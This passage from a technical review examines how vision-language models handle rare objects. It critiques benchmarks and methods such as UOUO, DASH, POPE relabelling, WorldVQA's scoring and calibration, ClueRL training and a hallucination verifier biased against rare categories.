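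Part of the excess may come from using CLIP to choose the distractors. LLaVA models process images with a CLIP encoder, so they are most likely to confuse the objects that CLIP represents as similar. This could explain why they lost more than GPT-4o or Gemini. The explanation fits CogVLM less well, because its encoder is related to CLIP and yet the model lost only 17 points, though from a lower starting score.

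Some of the questions with similar distractors may also have two right answers. GPT-4-Turbo listed objects separately for each sub-sector, so the full list probably includes some objects under more than one name, and the paper describes no step for merging duplicates. If "waste basket" and "trash bin" were both categories, their average embeddings would be nearly identical. The selection method would then tend to put them on the same canvas, and the scoring would count only one as correct.

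### What the task leaves out

The prompt lets a model answer "none" when the object is missing, but Pi and colleagues report no such trials. "None" is therefore always wrong in the reported trials, so the task is in practice a forced choice. It tests whether a model can recognize an object, but not whether the model would report a flange spreader that isn't there, which is the kind of error the DASH search looks for.

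The choice is also fairly easy when the distractors are random. A model that has never seen slab tongs can look for something like tongs, or rule out the other three objects if it recognizes them. Scores are much lower when models have to name rare things without options. The best model on WorldVQA was right 47.4% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Similar distractors make UOUO a stricter test of names, since the word "tongs" doesn't help a model choose between four kinds of tongs. But they also make the objects harder to tell apart by sight, and the score combines the two difficulties.

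### How rare the objects are

Pi and colleagues didn't check how often the objects on GPT-4-Turbo's list appear in any training data. They say the tools are well outside the range of ImageNet, COCO and Open Images, a large set of labelled photographs. But a random sample of 100 categories in their appendix includes "Waste basket", "Climbing rope", "Springform pan" and "Broom", which is also an ImageNet category. Others, such as "Wall Hooks for Art", are ordinary things with unusual names. A few, such as "Disc golf basket welder", look more like descriptions than established names, and an image search for them may return pictures of something else.

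The cleaning step may have removed some of the rarest objects. The classifier's inputs include a CLIP score for how well a picture matches the category's name. That score should be low for objects CLIP hasn't learned to recognize, so the classifier could reject a correct picture of a very obscure object as an irrelevant search result.

The source of the names may also favour OpenAI's models. The test includes only objects that GPT-4-Turbo could name, and GPT-4-Turbo then had the highest position accuracy with random distractors, closely followed by GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of bias, because these were among the strongest models of the time, and a model that knows a tool's name from text may not recognise the tool in a picture. A fairer list would combine suggestions from several companies' models with names from trade catalogues.

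*IMPRINT* (2026) checks its list more carefully. It introduces HSSD-rare, a test in which a simulated robot must find a named object. The researchers compared its labels with those of COCO and of LVIS, which has many more categories, and found no match for 41.68% of them, versus 24.00% for an earlier set. They counted a label as matched even if only the main noun was the same, so "slab tongs" would match "tongs". They also had a language model rate each category's rarity from 1 to 5, but these ratings are open to the same doubts as GPT-4-Turbo's list.

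### Newer tests with tools

UOUO's images are available only on request, and the newest model in its published scores is GPT-4o. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a related test that includes more recent models. It gave 32 models a task, such as cutting vegetables, and a picture of several numbered objects, and asked which ones to use. At the easiest level, which requires only recognising a conventional tool, GPT-5 scored 90.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 93.0%, compared with 91.7% to 96.2% for people. On the whole test, which also covers damaged tools and improvised substitutes, GPT-5 had the highest score of any model at 62.2%, while the lowest-scoring person reached 87.9%.

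The scores by setting don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models have a long-tail problem with tools. GPT-5 scored 67.5% in professional settings and 66.8% in industrial ones, but only 58.0% in daily life, and most of the other models also did worse in daily life than in either specialist setting. People did best in daily life and worst in professional settings. Rarity could still lower models' scores, because the settings may contain different shares of hard questions and a workshop scene can contain familiar tools. Experts checked the pictures, but about 90% came from an OpenAI image generator, which could have drawn unusual tools badly.

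Unlike UOUO, PhysToolBench includes questions whose correct answer is "None". One set tests whether models notice that a tool is unusable, such as a cracked plunger. GPT-5 scored 36.8% on these questions, while Prismatic-7B scored 56.0%, despite scoring only 12.6% on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues looked at Prismatic's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "None" regardless of the picture. The models that answered "yes" to everything on POPE had the opposite bias. The plunger is in the picture, so the usual mistake here is about the tool's condition rather than its presence.

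Surgical instruments provide clearer evidence that exposure matters. *SurgNarrator* (2026) tests how well models recognise tools in three sets of surgical videos. It uses mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model ranks frames with a tool above frames without it. CLIP averaged 25.2, while SurgNarrator, which was trained on surgical video, averaged 50.5. MedSigLIP, which was trained on other kinds of medical images, did no better than CLIP. The improvement therefore seems to require surgical training data, but such data teaches a model the general look of an operation as well as the instruments.

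### A control for rarity

Isolating the effect of rarity requires testing both rare and common objects, each with random and with similar distractors. UOUO tests only rare objects. GPT-4o scored about 88% on it with random distractors and 68% with similar ones. If the model scored 95% and 75% on common objects, rarity would lower its score by 7 points with either kind of distractor, and similar distractors would be equally harmful for rare and common objects. If it instead scored 95% and 90% on common objects, similar distractors would lower its score by 5 points for common objects and 20 for rare ones, so rarity would make the model much more likely to confuse similar objects. UOUO's published scores are compatible with either result, or with rarity having no effect.

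The two groups of objects would need the same image search, cleaning and background removal. Caption counts could identify the rare objects, and the names should be about equally descriptive, because "coffee roaster" is a better clue to the object than "martingale". Similarity is the hardest thing to match. CLIP may place two obscure tools close together only because it represents both poorly, even when a person could easily tell them apart. Rare pairs might then be easier to distinguish by eye than common pairs with the same MMD, so human similarity ratings would be a better basis for matching.

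Another approach is to keep the test pictures the same and change the model's training data. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) partly does this by testing three general models on seven surgical instruments, before and after further training on 2,324 frames from prostate operations. A second copy of each model, trained on surgical frames without the tested instruments, would show how much of any improvement comes from training on the instruments themselves.

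To measure hallucination as well, the benchmark would need some canvases that lack the named object, so that "none" is the right answer. Researchers could then directly compare the false-positive rates for rare and common names, with the same pictures on the canvas.

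## Rare objects reported when absent: the DASH search

DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) looks only for cases where a model reports an object that isn't there, an error that UOUO's published trials leave out. The method, introduced by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein in *DASH* (2025), searches a large collection of web images for groups of similar pictures in which a vision-language model says "yes" when asked about an absent object. They applied it to three small models: PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on Vicuna and the other on Mistral. Across 380 kinds of object, from apples to ptarmigans, they found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 groups.

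### Searching for images that fool a model

The search begins with queries generated by two methods. In DASH-LLM, the language model Llama-3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes often associated with an object but not containing it. The example in the instructions for "hummingbird" is a garden full of red flowers. The descriptions can't mention any part of the object or use any part of its name, so those for "firetruck" can't include "fire" or "truck". The first drafts sometimes broke these rules, so the researchers had Llama check and rewrite its list.

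In DASH-OPT, an image generator draws a picture from each description, and an optimisation program then changes the picture in 25 small steps. At each step, the program adjusts the generator's starting noise and its numerical encoding of the text to raise the probability that the model answers "yes", while keeping the probability that a separate object detector finds the object low. The detector is needed because the program could otherwise get a "yes" about a leopard most easily by adding a leopard to the picture.

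One run for "leopard" began with a picture of cracks in a rock. PaliGemma's probability of answering "yes" was 0.04 at the start, 0.06 after 10 steps, 0.75 after 15 and 0.79 at the end, while the detector's probability stayed at zero. The final picture contained beads, which the description hadn't mentioned. Because more steps don't always raise the probability, DASH keeps the best picture from each run. A run for "bathtub", for example, reached 0.71 after 20 steps but fell to 0.47 after 25.

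A generated picture might fool a model only because of a flaw in the picture. Both methods therefore use their queries to find existing images in ReLAION-5B, a public collection of billions of images from the web. The search retrieves the images closest to each query according to CLIP and keeps those in which the model reports that the object is visible but the detector's confidence that it is there never exceeds 0.1 anywhere in the image. These images become new queries to find similar ones. The researchers also remove near-duplicates and group the remaining images by visual similarity. Wrong answers on dozens of similar images suggest a consistent weakness rather than a chance error.

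Ordinary test collections can miss these weaknesses. PaliGemma reported apples in pictures of colourful wellington boots and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. For a sample of such pictures, the researchers looked up the most similar images in COCO and in Objects365, a labelled collection of 1.7 million images. None of those images led the model to report an absent object.

### When a name stands in for the object

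The groups often show something connected with the object's name. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a bird of cold and mountainous regions, in 613 images found with text queries and 5,079 found with optimised ones. Many of these images show mountains with no bird. Several American mountains are named Ptarmigan Peak, so the model may have learned from photo captions to connect the word with mountains. Augustin and colleagues looked up several of the pictured mountains and found they had unrelated names, so the model wasn't just recognising peaks with that name.

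PaliGemma could have learned the same connection from the bird's habitat, because photographs of ptarmigans often have mountains in the background. Researchers could test this by asking the model about a bird that lives in the same places but has no mountains named after it. If PaliGemma also reported that bird in these pictures, the habitat alone could explain the error.

Baumkuchen is a layered German cake. The text queries found 3,028 images in which the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a baumkuchen that wasn't there. The images showed things like German festivals, traditional buildings and cultural goods. The model may have learned little about the word except that it is German. Optimised queries also found groups of 111 images with fountain pens and 66 with wooden kitchen utensils, which this explanation doesn't fit as well.

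The same model reported a "bluehead", which is a fish, in 76 images of blue furniture and interiors, apparently because the name contains "blue". The Vicuna version reported a "beehive" in 129 images that included many portraits of women, probably because the word also refers to a tall hairstyle. If a woman in a portrait does have that hairstyle, "yes" is a defensible answer and the mistake is in the choice of meaning.

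Names can't explain all the false reports. PaliGemma reported a hockey puck in pictures of stacked oranges, perhaps because of their round shape. Augustin and colleagues present all these cases as illustrations and don't count how many groups have each cause. They also didn't test the role of names by asking about the same pictures with a different name for the object, as Parashar and colleagues did for recognition. If LLaVA-NeXT stopped reporting the bluehead in blue living rooms when asked about it by its scientific name, *Thalassoma bifasciatum*, the word "blue" would be the likely cause.

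Across 11 wordings of the rest of the question, the images DASH had found still produced a "yes" 69% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the model and query method. The main exception was PaliGemma with the wording "Is OBJ in the image?", where OBJ stands for the object's name. Its developers had used that wording in training, and only 35% of the images found by text queries and 28% of those found by optimised queries still produced a "yes". Training on one wording evidently gave limited protection against the others.

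### Object frequency and false positives

To test whether rarity matters, Augustin and colleagues used Open Images, which has about nine million pictures. They grouped its objects by number of training images and ran both searches on every group. The rarest objects averaged 506 images each, while common ones had tens of thousands. For all three models, the search found the most false positives per object among the rarest objects and far fewer among common ones. Optimised queries had their biggest advantage over text queries on common objects, where mistakes were harder to find.

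For PaliGemma, these counts come from its training data, because its developers trained it on Open Images with a similar question. Its training therefore included more images of common objects and more examples of the question about them. The additional examples of the question can't be the whole explanation, since the LLaVA-NeXT models were not trained on Open Images and showed the same trend. Augustin and colleagues suggest that object frequencies in Open Images may resemble those in other large datasets, including the one used to train LLaVA-NeXT's CLIP encoder.

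The experiment is good evidence that the search succeeds more easily with rare objects. It is weaker evidence that models are more likely to say "yes" when a rare object is absent, because it counts the images found rather than their share of the tested images that lack the object. A common object is likely to appear in many pictures of its usual surroundings, and the detector removes those, so fewer pictures can be counted.

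Suppose the search retrieves 1,000 kitchen scenes for "pot" and 1,000 mountain scenes for "ptarmigan", and that 300 of the kitchens have no pot while 990 of the mountain scenes have no ptarmigan. If the model wrongly says "yes" to 20% of the pictures without the object in both cases, the search finds 60 false positives for the pot and 198 for the ptarmigan, even though the model's error rate is the same. The second round of retrieval widens the gap, because each of these images becomes a new query. A fairer comparison would use the share of "yes" answers among images that the detector had passed.

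*Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) uses a measure closer to this and reports the opposite relation. For two models that process three-dimensional scans of scenes, the researchers divided the number of scenes in which a model wrongly reported an object by the number of scenes without that object. This rate closely followed the object's frequency, so the models falsely reported common objects more often than rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the models repeating the most common elements. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) also lists high frequency in training data as a possible cause of invented objects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 invented objects even in captions for its own training images.

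Both relations could hold. A model describing a room is unlikely to mention a ptarmigan unprompted, so the objects it invents are mostly common ones. DASH names the object in its question, so the model has to judge a word it may have learned from very few pictures. DASH also searches for the images on which a model does worst, whereas the 3D study averages over all its test scenes. A model could report absent ptarmigans only rarely overall and still do so in thousands of mountain pictures.

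A strong prior towards common things would produce the pattern in the 3D study, but it doesn't predict the DASH trend. That trend fits better with models learning names from too few pictures, as in the example of the wormsnake and leaves. The optimised searches also found auroras and surreal artwork in which models reported ptarmigans, though these images have little to do with the bird or its surroundings. These errors may come from internal activity that the image doesn't support, but an optimiser that tries thousands of changes may also find odd weaknesses that seldom matter in use.

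### How reliable the "absent" labels are

DASH relies on the OWLv2 detector to establish that an object is absent. To check the detector, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten random images per object from PaliGemma's optimised search. The object was present in 5.2% of the images and 7.8% were ambiguous, leaving 87% as clear false positives.

If the detector missed rare objects more often than common ones, it would exaggerate the frequency trend, because correct "yes" answers about rare objects would count as hallucinations. The manual check gives little sign of this, since most objects had no errors in their ten images and the examples of missed objects are mainly everyday things. The detector overlooked pots and faucets in plain view, didn't count vans or trucks as cars, and didn't recognise plush mice and coloured eggs.

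However, ten images are too few to show that any single object is absent from nearly all of its images. If 26% of the images for an object contained it, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The check also covers only one model and one of the two query methods.

People may have trouble with rare objects too. The annotators could not tell whether some chicken dishes were kai yang, a Thai recipe, and a reverse image search identified one as a kebab. They also found it hard to rule out cowries, small sea snails. A ptarmigan in white winter plumage would be easy to miss in a photograph of a snowy slope. Specialists could settle some of these cases, but others depend on details too small to see. Augustin and colleagues don't compare the shares of ambiguous images for rare and common objects, so the effect of this ambiguity on the frequency trend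 is uncertain.

An automatic check for hallucinations can be biased against rare objects, which is some reason for caution about DASH's detector. *CLOSE* (2026) combines four signals to judge, without human labels, whether an object that a model mentions is in the image. On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with many more object categories than COCO, rare categories (those mentioned at most five times in the test runs) made up 5–8% of the mentions but 29–50% of those that one of the signals ranked as most suspicious. Between 52% and 67% of these suspicious rare objects were actually present. This signal works differently from DASH's detector, and combining it with the other three reduced the bias.

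### Label errors in POPE

Label errors also affect tests of common objects. On POPE, PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. Augustin and colleagues re-examined these images and found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous. The other 71, about half, were clear hallucinations.

This recheck covered only the answers that POPE had marked as false positives, but Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 POPE images. Of the labels marking an object as absent, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, compared with 9.3% and 13.8% of the labels marking an object as present.

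Objects wrongly labelled absent were often hard to notice, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. When an object was wrongly labelled present, the image usually showed a look-alike or something related, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli.

In POPE, 0.3% of the "absent" labels were wrong for randomly chosen objects, compared with 2.6% for popular objects and 2.2% for objects that often appear with those in the picture. An object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed. Tests that use such objects can therefore count a correct answer as a hallucination more often than tests that use random objects.

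Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of false positives on the random questions for most of the 17 models, because many of their "present" answers had matched labels that were wrong. For InternVL2.5-26B, the number rose from 60 to 111. On the adversarial questions, the number of false positives fell slightly. The corrections also changed the ranking by average F1, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first to tenth and Ovis2-4B rising from third to first.

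Later work confirms that many apparent errors on POPE come from its labels. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides when a model can answer after a single view of an image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these single-view answers were wrong. When Neuhaus and Hein's labels are used instead, 137 of those answers are correct, 41 are excluded as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong.

### The DASH-B benchmark

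Many models now get over 90% of POPE's questions right for both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to compare them. Augustin and colleagues therefore built a harder test, DASH-B, from some of the images they had found. It has 2,682 images covering 70 objects. For each object, between 3 and 50 images lack it and an equal number clearly show it. The images without the object had to fool two further models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B, and two people checked that the object was absent.

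The table shows results for some of the models, in percent. The POPE scores for GPT-4o-mini and the InternVL models come from an earlier publication, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | DASH-B false-positive rate | DASH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 95.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6 | 77.5 | 42.7 | 97.8 |
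| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 90.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8 | 74.1 | 49.7 | 97.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.6 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 96.2 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 87.7 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 88.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 93.4 |
| Ovis2-4B | 90.3 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 98.6 |

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest POPE score in the table but the highest accuracy on DASH-B. The other models find nearly all the objects that are present, but also report 40% to 69% of the absent ones as present. Larger models aren't reliably better, since InternVL2.5-78B had more false positives than InternVL2.5-26B.

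These rates don't describe ordinary use, because every absent-object image in DASH-B had already caused errors in several models. The choice of images may also favour models that differ from those used in the search. If GPT-4o-mini has different weaknesses from the open models, a test built from the images it handles worst could reverse the ranking. DASH-B also doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the published scores combine all 70 objects. Separate scores for rare and common objects would help, but only if the images for both groups were equally hard.

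Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, includes some newer models. In March 2026 it listed accuracies of 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.3% for InternVL-3.5-8B and 55.8% for InternVL-3.5-14B. If these scores are for DASH-B, the last is not far above chance. The page also lists models trained further with the method from *FINER* (2026), which uses pairs of questions with true and false details. The training raised InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy to 74.5% but lowered LLaVA-1.6's from 58.0% to 57.4%. Neither this list nor the original leaderboard includes a large commercial model newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024, so little can be inferred from the results about the leading systems of 2026.

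### Training on the images that caused errors

Augustin and colleagues also used the images they found to retrain PaliGemma. For each object, they added 200 images without it and 400 with it, and held back one group of similar images for testing. The original model scored 0% on the held-back groups because they contained only images in which it had wrongly reported the object. The retrained model scored 77.7%.

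This figure could exaggerate the improvement, since a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The retrained model did become somewhat too cautious. Its recall on ordinary images from Objects365 fell from 69.0% to 56.6%, perhaps because the new training images showed objects prominently, while the objects in Objects365 images are often small.

The researchers then repeated the training with images from Objects365 as the positive examples for its objects. Accuracy on the held-back groups rose less, to 57.6%, but recall on Objects365 improved to 73.0%. On DASH-B, the false-positive rate fell from 73.6% to 54.1% while recall rose from 86.4% to 90.0%. A general shift towards answering "no" would have lowered recall, so the model had become better at telling when these objects were present. Because the training added examples both with and without each object, the results don't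 show which kind the original model had lacked.

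## Naming rare things with confidence: WorldVQA

In *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a model has to name what a picture shows, without the four options in UOUO or the suggested name in DASH's questions. The benchmark has 3,500 questions in nine categories, from nature to sports. The answers include the chestnut shortwing (a bird), the Cape of Good Hope, a vehicle's roll cage and the iPhone 17 Pro. An answer must be at least as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

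The researchers work at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and they tested these alongside competitors' models. They left out questions that require arithmetic, reading text in the picture or knowing a second fact. For example, a model may fail to say when a company was founded because it doesn't recognise the logo or because it doesn't know the date. Asking only for the company's name rules out the second cause.

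### How the researchers checked questions and answers

Ten annotators chose entities from internal word lists, found pictures on the web and wrote the questions, 36% of which are in Chinese. They discarded pictures that contained text giving away the answer or that could reasonably show something else. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each picture contained enough information to determine the answer, and an annotator who hadn't seen the reference answer tried to answer the question. The team re-examined every question where the annotator's answer differed from the reference answer.

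Gemini 3 Pro later got the highest score on the test. A model probably accepts a picture as proof of a name more often if it recognises the thing, so this check may have removed some questions that Gemini would have got wrong. The team also used GPT and Kimi models to suggest further entities. The paper includes no test of whether either step favoured the models involved.

The researchers checked for contamination, meaning test pictures that models had already seen in training, by comparing each picture with those in LAION and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used embeddings designed to detect copies and discarded any picture with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one in those collections (identical pictures score 1). They replaced many of the discarded pictures with screenshots from videos. These steps make it harder for a model to answer by remembering a particular picture,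 but they can't rule out copies in companies' private training data. The questions are also public now, so newer models may have trained on them.

GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, judged each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Zhou and colleagues checked 160 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with three. However, the judge receives only text, and its instructions tell it to accept answers that are more specific than the reference. In one example from the instructions, the reference is "high winds", and the judge should accept the answer that the picture shows a severe storm, most likely a tornado or hurricane. If the picture showed only bent trees, the judge would still give full credit for a hallucinated tornado.

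### Rarity inferred from difficulty

Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA*, the company's announcement, describes an explicit separation of common ("head") and rare ("tail") knowledge, intended to show how performance falls as things become more obscure. But neither the announcement nor the paper gives separate scores for the two groups. The annotators had instructions to choose entities of varying prevalence, and the only labels in the paper are for difficulty. Zhou and colleagues assigned these by running five leading models, which they don't name, on every candidate question:

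- They discarded questions that all five models answered correctly.
- Easy questions had more than three correct answers. They make up 31% of the final set, after the researchers randomly removed some of them.
- Medium questions had one or two correct answers and make up 41%.
- Hard questions had none and make up 28%. People reviewed all of these again for errors and unclear pictures.

These definitions leave out questions with exactly three correct answers, which presumably count as easy.

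The researchers looked up each entity's frequency rank only afterwards, using the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open recreation of CLIP, and compared the ranks across difficulty levels. Easy questions were mostly about the most frequent terms, while medium and hard ones were more often about rarer terms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from scarce knowledge and not from ambiguous pictures or faulty labels.

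The comparison shows that rare entities are harder on average, but they may also look more alike. A model has to tell the chestnut shortwing apart from many other small birds, whereas few places look like a famous landmark. The human review removes pictures that don't determine the answer, but it doesn't make the remaining ones equally easy to tell apart. The ranks are also based on names, so, like other caption counts, they can make a common object seem rare if its name is rare.

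Choosing questions by difficulty also affects the scores. If easy questions had three or four correct answers out of five and medium ones had one or two, the average accuracy of the five models on the final set must lie between 27% and 41%:

- lowest average = 0.31 × 3/5 + 0.41 × 1/5 ≈ 0.27
- highest average = 0.31 × 4/5 + 0.41 × 2/5 ≈ 0.41

A single model could do better than this average. Even so, the fact that every model scored below 50% is not very informative, because the researchers removed questions that models found easy. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would correctly name things in everyday pictures.

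### Scores and kinds of wrong answer

The table shows results, in percent, for some of the 16 models. The results exclude questions about notable people because several companies' models refuse to identify anyone. The percentage of wrong or vague answers is 100 minus the percentages of correct and unattempted ones.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong or too vague | Correct when attempted |
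|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 0.1 | 63.0 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 59.8 | 38.1 |
| Seed-1.5-vision-pro | 34.9 | 1.6 | 63.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 9.1 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

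Zhou and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of hallucination, but some answers marked incorrect are true and only too vague. For the chestnut shortwing, the judge rejects "bird" as well as "robin", which is false. The researchers report that vague answers were frequent for nature and culture, but don't say how many there were. The share of false names is therefore lower than the fourth column suggests, by an unknown amount.

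The scores by category don't fit the researchers' description of models as "pop-culture savvy" but weak on nature and culture, which The Decoder repeated. Entertainment, which covers films and video games, was the weakest of the eight categories for 10 of the 16 models, while nature was the weakest only for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 29.0 on entertainment and 32.5 on nature. (All these scores are F-scores, which combine accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct.) Most models did do well on sports and brands. The researchers suggest that these are heavily represented in web data, but they don't test this by comparing how often each category appears.

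GPT-5.1 declined to answer far more often than the other models. Zhou and colleagues describe this as answering only when certain, but 71% of the answers it gave were marked wrong. Its caution would still help it under the penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5.1 would score −34.7 and GPT-5.2 −38.6, which reverses their order. Even Gemini 3 Pro would score −4.6, less than a model that never answered. The prompt asked the models only to give as much detail as possible, so they might have abstained more if they had known about such a penalty.

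### Stated confidence and accuracy

In a separate run, the researchers asked models for their best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A model that always gave 95% confidence and was right 45% of the time would have an ECE of 50 points. Kimi K2.5 had the best ECE, at 37.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% confidence for more than 85% of its answers. If its accuracy in this run was again about 47.4%, at most 56% of those answers were correct (47.4 ÷ 85), even if they included every correct answer.

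The second measure is a slope, which Moonshot AI describes as showing how sensitively accuracy follows confidence. The ideal value is 1, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.550. The slope seems to be another measure of average overconfidence, so it may add little new information. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Kimi's average confidence would then be its accuracy (46.3) plus its ECE (37.9), or 84.2. Dividing its accuracy by this average gives 46.3 ÷ 84.2, which is also 0.550.

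Neither measure would then show whether a model is more confident when it is right. A model that assigned 84.2% confidence to every answer could match Kimi on both measures, yet its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain. The distribution of confidence scores is more informative here. GPT-5.1 was the only model that clearly used low scores as well as high ones, although its ECE was slightly worse than Kimi's.

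The results also don't show whether confidence falls as entities become rarer, because WorldVQA doesn't report calibration by difficulty or frequency. They do show that models were far too confident on questions chosen to be hard. Separate calibration curves for common and rare entities, including the easy questions that the researchers removed, would show whether rarity makes the overconfidence worse.

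### Scores for newer models

Companies have since reported higher scores. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists 51.0 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and 53.0 for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October. The older Seed-1.5-vision-pro scored 34.9 in the original paper. A Meta model scored 49.4 in October using tools, which may allow it to look things up instead of recalling them.

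These are the companies' own figures, and the test conditions differ. Kimi K3's score is an average of five runs on a variant called "ForceAnswer". The same page also lists a score of 55.98 for the older Kimi K2.6, taken from another company's comparison in May. Kimi K3 may be worse at naming things than K2.6, but a difference in test conditions is at least as likely an explanation. The claim that no model reaches 50% is out of date, but it isn't clear which model is now best, and the page has no newer scores for Gemini, Claude or GPT models.

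### Finding the detail that identifies a thing

A model may fail to name something because it never learned the name, or because it doesn't connect the name with what it sees. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four open models, of up to 30 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers first asked the models 1,257 questions about facts, such as when the tower in a picture was built. On average, the models had misidentified the thing in the picture in 76.3% of their wrong answers. When given its name instead of the picture, they answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. So in roughly 65% of all errors, the model could recall the fact but had not recognised the thing.

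Min and colleagues then examined what kind of reasoning helps. In one of their examples, a model describes a campus with brick buildings and a large white dome, and guesses the University of Northern Iowa. In another attempt, it recognises the dome as the Carrier Dome and correctly names Syracuse University. They call a detail like the Carrier Dome an entity-recall clue. Many universities have brick buildings, so seeing them barely changes the odds between those universities, but recognising the Carrier Dome strongly favours Syracuse.

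To test the effect of clues, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. For each question, they chose a line of reasoning that ended in a wrong name and found the first wrong name in it. They inserted either a clue, a general description of the picture, or nothing at that point, and let the model continue eight times. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with inserting nothing.

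| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Clue | +13.3 | +7.2 |
| General description | +2.1 | −0.7 |

More description therefore improved recognition only a little, and it didn't help a model correct a wrong guess. But the clues were unusually strong hints. GPT-6.1 Sol was given the correct answer when it proposed them, and the researchers kept a clue only if another model, GPT-6 Luna, could name the thing from the clue alone. The experiment shows that models can use a decisive clue when given one, which is easier than finding it in the picture.

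The researchers developed a training method, ClueRL, to teach models to find clues themselves. It rewards a model for correct answers and gives extra credit to the words in its reasoning that state a clue. None of the things tested appeared in the training pictures. On WorldVQA's English questions, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 19.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 20.5% to 22.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 18.3% and 21.1%. Before ClueRL, the 9B model judged the Dead Sea by its shape and called it the Sea of Galilee. Afterward, it identified the lake from the rectangular evaporation ponds at its southern end.

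The clues explain only part of this small improvement. Min and colleagues found a clue in 30.4% of the WorldVQA pictures. For the 4B model, ClueRL raised accuracy by 2.3 points on those pictures and by 1.0 point on the rest. The rest are more than twice as numerous, so they account for about half of the total gain (0.304 × 2.3 ≈ 0.696 × 1.0 ≈ 0.7). The researchers suggest that the training also makes models look more closely at pictures without a clue. They acknowledge that ClueRL does nothing specific to stop a model from inventing details.

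This study qualifies Zhou and colleagues' view that the difficulty of WorldVQA comes from scarce knowledge. Models sometimes give a wrong name even though they have the knowledge to give the right one on another attempt. However, the insertion experiment excluded anything a model failed to name in all eight attempts, which probably includes many of the rarest things. After ClueRL, the 9B model still failed on almost 78% of the questions, so better reasoning recovered few of the missing answers.

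### Detectors that mistake rare for false

A system that tries to remove hallucinations can wrongly reject a rare object that is in the image. *CLOSE* describes a verifier that checks each object as a model writes a caption and makes the model rewrite the passage if the object seems absent. On AMBER, the verifier's bias against rare objects comes mainly from one of its four internal signals, which measures novelty.

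The verifier stores the model's internal state at the first token of each object it mentions, and compares every new mention with the ten most similar ones from other images:

novelty = −(average cosine similarity to the ten nearest stored mentions)

If the memory contains 200 mentions of dogs, a new dog may have ten neighbours with a similarity of about 0.95, which gives a novelty of −0.95. If the memory contains only one ptarmigan, nine of a new ptarmigan's ten neighbours must be other things, perhaps gulls and pigeons. An average similarity of 0.80 across the ten gives a novelty of −0.80, which is higher and therefore more suspicious. The ptarmigan gets this score even if it is in plain view, because the memory contains only one other ptarmigan.

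A rare category has at most five mentions in the test run, so at least six of the ten neighbours normally belong to other categories. Objects in that category may still have been common in the model's training data. The bias therefore comes from the verifier's memory and doesn't show that the model knows less about these objects.

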